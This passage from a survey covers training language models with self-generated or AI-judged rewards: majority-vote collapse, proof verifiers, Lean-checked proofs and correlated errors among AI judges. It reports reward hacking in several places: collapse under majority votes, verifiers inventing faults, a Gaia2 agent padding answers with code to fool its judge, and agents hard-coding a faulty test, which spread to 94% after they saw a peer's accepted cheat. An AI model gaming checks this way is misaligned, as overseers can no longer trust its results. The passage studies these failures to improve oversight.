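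The stability of training depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In three repetitions, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. The smallest set was stable even though the model saw each problem 600 times, compared with about 37 times in the set of 512.

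This helps explain why TTRL succeeded, since it trains on one small test at a time. MATH-500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but Zuo and colleagues trained on it for only ten passes.

Training on a small set of problems can help even when the majority votes are wrong. A study by He and colleagues used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The researchers suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. This might explain why training does little damage, but it does not explain why the model improved on other problems.

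He and colleagues also propose using the collapse to test a model's potential. They track reward accuracy, the share of attempts for which the majority vote and the answer key assign the same reward. The "model collapse step" is the step at which this share falls below 1%. Models that collapse later should gain more from ordinary RLVR. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models from three families reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. Ranking the models by how late they collapsed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their gains from training with the answer key. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

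Seven models are a small sample. The test also requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. The training needs none, but reward accuracy is measured against an answer key. A developer without a key would need another sign of collapse, and agreement among the answers would not be enough because it also rises in healthy runs.

### How problems influence one another

Two papers from October 2026 try to explain what the theorem leaves out. Both start from the fact that a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem also changes its answers to others.

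Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses this to explain why training on large sets collapses. A model trained on N yes-or-no questions might lean towards "yes" on half of them and "no" on the rest. Some of its parameters affect only one question and change only when that question comes up. Others make "yes" more likely on all the questions, and these change with every question.

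For three votes per question, the average push towards the majority is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of "yes". If zᵢ is the log-odds of "yes" on question i, then

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N)·F(zᵢ) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩,

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared influence and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions. The first term sharpens each question separately. The second moves all of them together, and it is zero as long as the "yes" and "no" questions balance.

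Random sampling soon upsets the balance. Suppose it makes "yes" slightly more likely everywhere. While p is between about 21% and 79%, questions that lean towards "yes" then push harder in their direction and those that lean towards "no" push less, so the imbalance grows. Once the model is more certain than that, the imbalance shrinks. Sharpening each question takes longer when there are more questions, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

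N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F\*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F\* is the largest possible push and F(a) is the push at the model's starting confidence. Doubling the shared influence cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

In one set of Ding's simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% because the model gave every question the same answer. The threshold's similarity to the 512 problems of He and colleagues is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the strength of the shared influence.

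Better evidence comes from a small neural network that Ding trained to compare two sums of three digits. One version cancelled any change that pushed all answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. When Ding restored the shared push, the network collapsed again, and a strong enough push made it collapse in nearly every run. But forecasts based on the network before training were right only 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced did not preserve accuracy, because the network settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

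Wilson and colleagues use the same shared parameters to explain why wrong votes often do little harm. They calculated the parameter updates that majority votes and correct answers would produce from the same attempts. For batches of at least 64 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but by a first-order estimate, the update based on votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

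The errors that wrong votes introduce into a model's updates can largely cancel out if they point in different directions. The sum of 256 unrelated errors of equal size is about 16 times as large as one error, whereas 256 equal updates in the same direction add up to 256 times one update. On all five models tested, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

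The researchers confirmed that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They measured the similarity of two updates on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the similarity at about 1. Flipping the same share according to the length of the answer reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13. A language model judge that favours long answers would make length-dependent errors like these.

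Training also corrected some wrong majority answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce.

Rewards based on correct answers still worked better than majority rewards. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with correct answers. Single-attempt accuracy differed much less, rising 23.7 points with majority rewards and 26.2 points with correct answers. Majority rewards mostly taught the model to give in one attempt answers it could already reach by voting.

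### Where the findings conflict

The corrected majorities contradict the theorem's assumption that the majority never changes. He and colleagues checked that assumption on problems trained one at a time, where no other problem could influence the answer. In ordinary training, nearly all the change in a problem's answers comes from training on other problems. The theorem therefore describes an isolated problem well, but it does not predict what happens when a model trains on thousands of problems together.

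Ding's findings differ from those of Wilson and colleagues mainly in setting. Both papers attribute the danger to changes that affect many problems in the same way. Wilson and colleagues studied the first 20 steps, well before the collapses that He and colleagues saw with similar models. Even then, the errors from different steps had a slight common direction (an average similarity of 0.03, against 0.001 for random rewards) and added up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The instability Ding describes could start from a bias of that size, but neither paper shows that this happens in a language model.

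Their practical advice does conflict. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, and warn that errors could accumulate when a model sees the same ones repeatedly. In He and colleagues' experiments, the stable runs were the ones that repeated a few problems, and Ding's theory also favours small sets. Wilson and colleagues did not test their advice in long runs, so the evidence for long runs favours small sets.

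Whether more votes per problem help prevent collapse is also unresolved. In Ding's simulations, more votes made collapse less likely. But He et al. found that training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while it remained stable for a full pass through the data with 8. Ding measured how many problems it takes to cause a collapse and He et al. measured how soon it happens, but this difference does not explain why the effects go in opposite directions. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still described the lack of a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable as an obstacle to designing better methods.

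### Adding a second source of evidence

Some researchers try to make the vote more reliable. Du and colleagues take a second vote from a temporary copy of the model, updated to make its most confident outputs less likely. They choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), which favours answers that do well in both. Suppose a wrong answer gets 50% of the first vote but only 10% of the second, while the right answer gets 30% and 25%. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the right one 0.27, so the right answer becomes the label. The method raised Llama's average from 27.8% with ordinary majority voting to 31.4%, almost the same as with the answer key. Qwen3-8B-Base improved only from 50.2% to 50.9%.

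*Co-rewarding* (2025) also collects votes on a rephrased version of each question. It reports more stable training on three Qwen models whose accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. A wrong answer would still win these votes if the model kept favoring it after the question was reworded and the model's confidence changed. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a check by an external tool, which can overturn a common wrong answer before training reinforces it.

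On some tasks, a model can usefully check its own answers. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then checked whether it used the right numbers and gave the right total. Using this check as the reward worked much better than rewarding confidence. The check became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to exploit the check's errors, but then recovered. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two prompts for the check. The base version learned with only one of them.

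## Mathematical proofs checked by models and by programs

Checking a proof is harder than checking a Countdown answer, which takes only a little arithmetic. Someone has to confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones, and a single bad step can invalidate a long proof. Researchers have tried to automate this by training language models to grade proofs written in ordinary language, and by having models write proofs in a formal language that a program can check completely.

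### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. A program that compares only final answers marks the first answer correct, so training would reinforce the trick. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, but finds that this gap shrinks for the best models.

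Many proof problems have no final answer to check. For example, every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same conclusion, so only the argument can be graded.

Learning to solve problems does not necessarily teach a model to grade solutions. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. But *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was only 50% accurate when grading IMO proofs.

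### Training a model to grade proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training the grader and the prover together. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

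The researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores. It reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any faults and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. For example, scoring a proof 1 when the experts scored it 0.5 gives a reward of 0.5.

The verifier can get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the fault. Models seem prone to this. *Stress-Testing* found that they were good at guessing whether a proof was correct but much worse at justifying the verdict in detail. An invented fault is also useless to a model trying to repair its proof.

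To close the loophole, experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults it reported were real and justified its score. The researchers used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which grades analyses rather than proofs. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so analyses with invented faults no longer received high rewards. This is a single level of recursive critique, in which models criticise other models' criticism.

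The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier then supplied rewards for the generator, the model that writes proofs. Before training in self-assessment, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. It could repair a proof when the verifier pointed out the flaws, but it did not check its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

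Shao and colleagues therefore had the generator follow each proof with an assessment of it, and rewarded both:

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the rating of its written assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the assessment gets the top rating, m = 1, the rewards are as follows:

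| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns more reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming that it succeeded, and it earns even more for fixing the proof. But the score s comes from the verifier, which can be wrong. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the generator gets the full reward for calling that proof perfect. In effect, training rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, and this encourages honesty only when the verifier is right.

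### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. To preserve the generation-verification gap, the verifier had to learn from these harder proofs too. Shao and colleagues devised a rule for labeling them automatically. The verifier writes n analyses of each proof, and any analysis that reports a fault gets m meta-checks. An analysis counts as valid if most of its meta-checks confirm it. The proof is labeled with the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided at least k valid analyses gave that score.

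Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Five of the eight analyses find nothing wrong, one gives the proof 0.5, and two give it 0. If at least three of the five meta-checks confirm each of the two analyses that gave 0, the proof is labelled 0. If only one of the two gets that many confirmations, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert. If the meta-checks reject all three reports of faults, the proof is labelled 1.

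Repetition makes a mediocre verifier more useful. Suppose it detects a particular flaw in 20% of its analyses and the meta-checks are always correct. With eight analyses, the rule labels the proof correctly about half the time, sets it aside about a third of the time, and wrongly gives it full marks about a sixth of the time. With 64 analyses, it would almost never give the proof full marks. But if the verifier never detects the flaw, more analyses do not help. The proof gets full marks, and the next version of the verifier is trained on that label to accept similar proofs.

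The rule replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no agreement rate. The approach is plausible because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. The specialists in *DeepFact*, for example, were much better at judging evidence than at finding errors unaided. However, the verifier and generator may well share blind spots, because the generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, and later verifiers start from a model trained on both tasks.

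For each competition problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts who took no part in this process graded the final results. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from IMO 2025 and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

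The proofs that experts marked as complete had passed all 64 checks, and the model could usually identify the real faults in the others. This agreement is the best evidence that the verifier works, though it comes from only 24 problems in three competitions. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a comparison, but that result is less informative because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

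Research proofs are usually much longer than competition solutions. To deal with this, Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. In one olympiad solution, a lemma showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma and contains both signs. Checking that step's module caught the mistake. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, this method found substantially more of the errors than asking a model to grade the whole proof.

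### Proofs that a program can check

In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel, rather than a language model, checks every step of a proof. Each statement is written as code with one exact meaning, and each step must follow from fixed logical rules. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

Lean is an unusually good source of rewards for hard problems because its kernel practically never accepts a wrong proof. When a model rarely succeeds, a checker with even a modest false positive rate would give most of the reward to wrong proofs.

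The main obstacle used to be the work of writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems made such work practical in 2026. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

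The kernel can have bugs, which a model in training might learn to exploit. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. The invalid proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

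Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. An AI system helped build a better tool for supervising AI systems, without anyone having to rely on its own claim that the tool was sound. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so Lean also includes a version written in another programming language. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to.

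### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need almost 23 years to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day.

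The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for its confidence:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
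- Several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. They read an exported copy, which hidden malicious code in the original files could not affect.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. The checks showed that the theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the proof checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results it depended on. A version that Anthropic staff and Claude shortened to about 76,000 lines also passed.

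None of this required a person to follow the argument. But the case was favourable, because people had decided what would count as success before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so Claude could not make its task easier by proving a slightly different theorem.

### What people still have to judge

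Often nobody has written and vetted the formal statement in advance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon come to light. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because a model can prove it and the kernel will accept the proof. Some mismatches are simpler. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

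In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much checking remains for people. In an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, the proofs contained 379 times as much text as the statements. The shortest statements would take minutes to read, but together the files introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's. An expert would have to compare each one with its usual meaning. The release's records listed it as reviewed by an AI agent. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about whether one of the formal results meant what OpenAI said it meant.

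Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can settle whether a formal statement matches an informal idea. To compare the two, a program would first need a formal version of the idea, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. This is a good argument about kernels, but it does not rule out using a language model that reads the statement and judges its meaning as an expert would. The result would then depend on AI feedback again, and the model might misunderstand the statement in the same way as the model that wrote it.

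People also have to decide whether a theorem matters. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a training loop that rewarded the number of accepted theorems would soon produce mostly trivial ones. Lean's acceptance of a proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

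### Using Lean to train a reader of ordinary proofs

A correct formal proof does not guarantee that an ordinary-language proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow did not match its written proof. A model translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, leaving a flaw in the original unnoticed.

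*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by pairing each step of a proof in ordinary language with matching Lean code. A Claude model writes both, without seeing whether Lean accepts the code. Lean then checks it. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. Because Lean can also reject sound mathematics that the model has coded badly, a second model tries to separate such failures from real errors. It also checks that the prose matches the code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without any human labelling.

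The researchers used these labels to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to check proofs in ordinary language, and never gave it the Lean code. The table compares the resulting model with Qwen3-4B trained on other data.

| Training | Proofs with every step judged correctly | Balanced accuracy on IMO-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Solving problems, with rewards for final answers | 48.3% | 52.4% |
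| Checking steps, with human labels | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Checking steps, with Lean's labels | 74.7% | 66.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and the accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%. The IMO-level column is the better test because people graded those proofs, while the proofs in the other column came from the same process as the Lean-labelled training data.

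Training on problem-solving raised the model's accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not improve checking at all. This counts against the hope that a model's judgement will improve automatically as it gets better at producing answers.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from Lean. The human labels covered mostly short solutions with final answers, not open-ended proofs, and training on them gave better results on a benchmark of similar solutions (83.0% against 74.9%). Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have a language model label the same proofs, which would have isolated Lean's contribution. Commercial models with no special training for the task scored between 80.7% and 85.4% on the IMO-level proofs.

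The labels are also noisy, mostly because sound proofs are labelled incorrect. In an early audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that usually came from bad Lean code. Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two most common remaining types. Rejecting good work is usually less harmful in training than accepting bad work, but it can make a verifier too strict.

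### Beyond mathematics and code

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using the same approach wherever an exact checker, such as a test suite for software or a simulator for science, can verify part of the work. The checker needs a precise definition of success, which can be as hard to write as the output is to judge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a cryptographic program can be proven to meet its specification even if the specification doesn't capture the security people wanted. A program could check that the cases cited in a legal memo exist and that the sums add up, but not whether the argument would persuade a judge.

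The DeepSeekMath-V2 method needs no formal language, so it could in principle apply more widely. But its labelling rule gives full marks to any proof in which the verifier finds no real fault. This makes sense in mathematics, where a proof without faults is a good proof, though an advertisement or a business plan can have no identifiable errors and still be poor.

Model verifiers outside mathematics are also easier to exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated environments, used a verifier that included a language model judge to reward an agent on search tasks. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its answers, which led the judge to accept wrong ones. The researchers had to notice this before they could stop it by adding a check on the style of the answers.

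## Models that grade other models and share their errors

Many developers already have one model grade another or let several judges vote. A second judge can help when the first accepts wrong answers, as the one in Gaia2 did, but only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may well miss the same mistakes.

### How much a second checker adds

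Suppose one checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of errors get past both. If the weaker checker misses every error that the better one misses, 10% get past both, and the weaker checker adds nothing. The share of errors that get through can therefore differ fivefold even though each checker's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept, which they call false agreement, is

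FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The joint miss rate, FA, lies between max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂). In the example, the two checkers have miss rates of 10% and 20%, so FA = 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 raises FA from 2% to 5%, so the second checker catches half of the better checker's misses, compared with four fifths if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation can be at most 0.67 with these miss rates, at which point the second checker misses everything the better one misses.

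Calculating ρ requires the correct answers, which developers usually don't have when they use AI judges. Most of the evidence therefore comes from benchmarks with an answer key.

### Similarity beyond what accuracy predicts

Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement c_obs is the average over all questions of

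Σₒ p₁(o)·p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. If every question has m options, the agreement expected from independent models is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The similarity score is then

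κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 64% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, κ is 0.44.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. They measured similarity and accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a capable judge resembles other accurate models and should score them highly. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

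In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Barring models from judging themselves, as some leaderboards do, therefore does not remove the bias, because a judge can still favor models similar to itself. A self-rewarding model is the extreme case because it judges its own answers.

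The researchers then grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared them with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. These results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, someone would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues know of no good way to do that.

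### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. The comparison with random picking overstates how much the models' errors are linked, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models that erred independently.

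Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 points. Pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a judge that marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own. Suppose such a judge is right on 80% of questions and grades a model that is right on 70%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The model gains 9 points for shared mistakes and loses 5 points on questions that only it answers correctly, so it scores 74%. A model that is right on 90% of questions would lose more than it gained, because the judge would reject its correct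 answers to every question the judge got wrong. Kim and colleagues consistently found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Used as a training reward, such a judge would discourage a model from surpassing it.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

When two judges agree, their verdicts alone don't show whether both are right or both have made the same mistake. To look for other signs, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families assess true and false claims, then compared the models' yes-or-no outputs with probes trained on their internal activity. When both methods were set to accept the same number of claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims by output and 9.1% by probe. The probes did better because each was more accurate, although their errors overlapped at least as much as those of the outputs.

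Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer, because the models contradict themselves. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that it is greater, both must be wrong about one of the two claims. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for how much of what the models jointly accept is false. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. This test cannot detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no count of verdicts can do so without further assumptions.

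They also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be shared errors. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen true claim, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets, and on some of those it did worse than guessing. Reading both models' activity worked no better than reading one model's. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, scored 0.90 on familiar data, so improving the general checker was more useful than training a detector specifically for shared errors.

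The models in this study answered with one word, without reasoning first, and judged fixed statements rather than each other's work. Reasoning might make them more accurate, but Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model checks what another has written.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Many shared errors occur because the judge does not know the answer either. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write 160 questions on business and finance, with full solutions. The same professionals then graded six models' responses. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and compared the experts' verdicts with those of five AI judges.

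The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when it had to pick the correct response from a pair. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| GPT-4o's own attempt at the question | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

All five judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly, and one, Phi 4, did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o judged these questions worse when it consulted its own answer, presumably because it marked responses against its own mistake. A human-written reference removed most of the difference. With such a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better than GPT-4o could without one.

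A correct reference answer helps the judges agree with the experts, even when a model wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with a human-written one. With a subtly wrong reference, agreement fell to 0.21. Such errors are easy to overlook. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

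These judges are old by 2026 standards, and newer models can answer more of the questions. But the same limit applies to harder questions, and judges matter most for training on problems that current models still get wrong.

### Judges of a different kind

If judges share errors because they work in similar ways, a judge with a different design might help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. They compared both with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements of single rubric criteria, all with human labels.

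The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two kinds of model made many of the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often.

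Some of these may not be errors. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, and the raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubric. Still, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets. This is a problem for a developer who wants to reproduce human ratings, whether or not these are errors, because agreement among the judges would look like evidence that they match the human ratings.

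Combining judges brought little improvement. In one setup, a decision model judged the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. When that language model was an inexpensive one, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the most favourable confidence cut-off. Majority votes did no better.

Large panels of judges help less than their size suggests because the judges' errors are correlated. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, averaging n judges reduces random error only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli that found about two judges' worth of independent information in a panel of nine leading models.

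### How cheating spreads among agents

Models can also lose their independence by seeing one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value for that one input.

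When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check had labelled submissions "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

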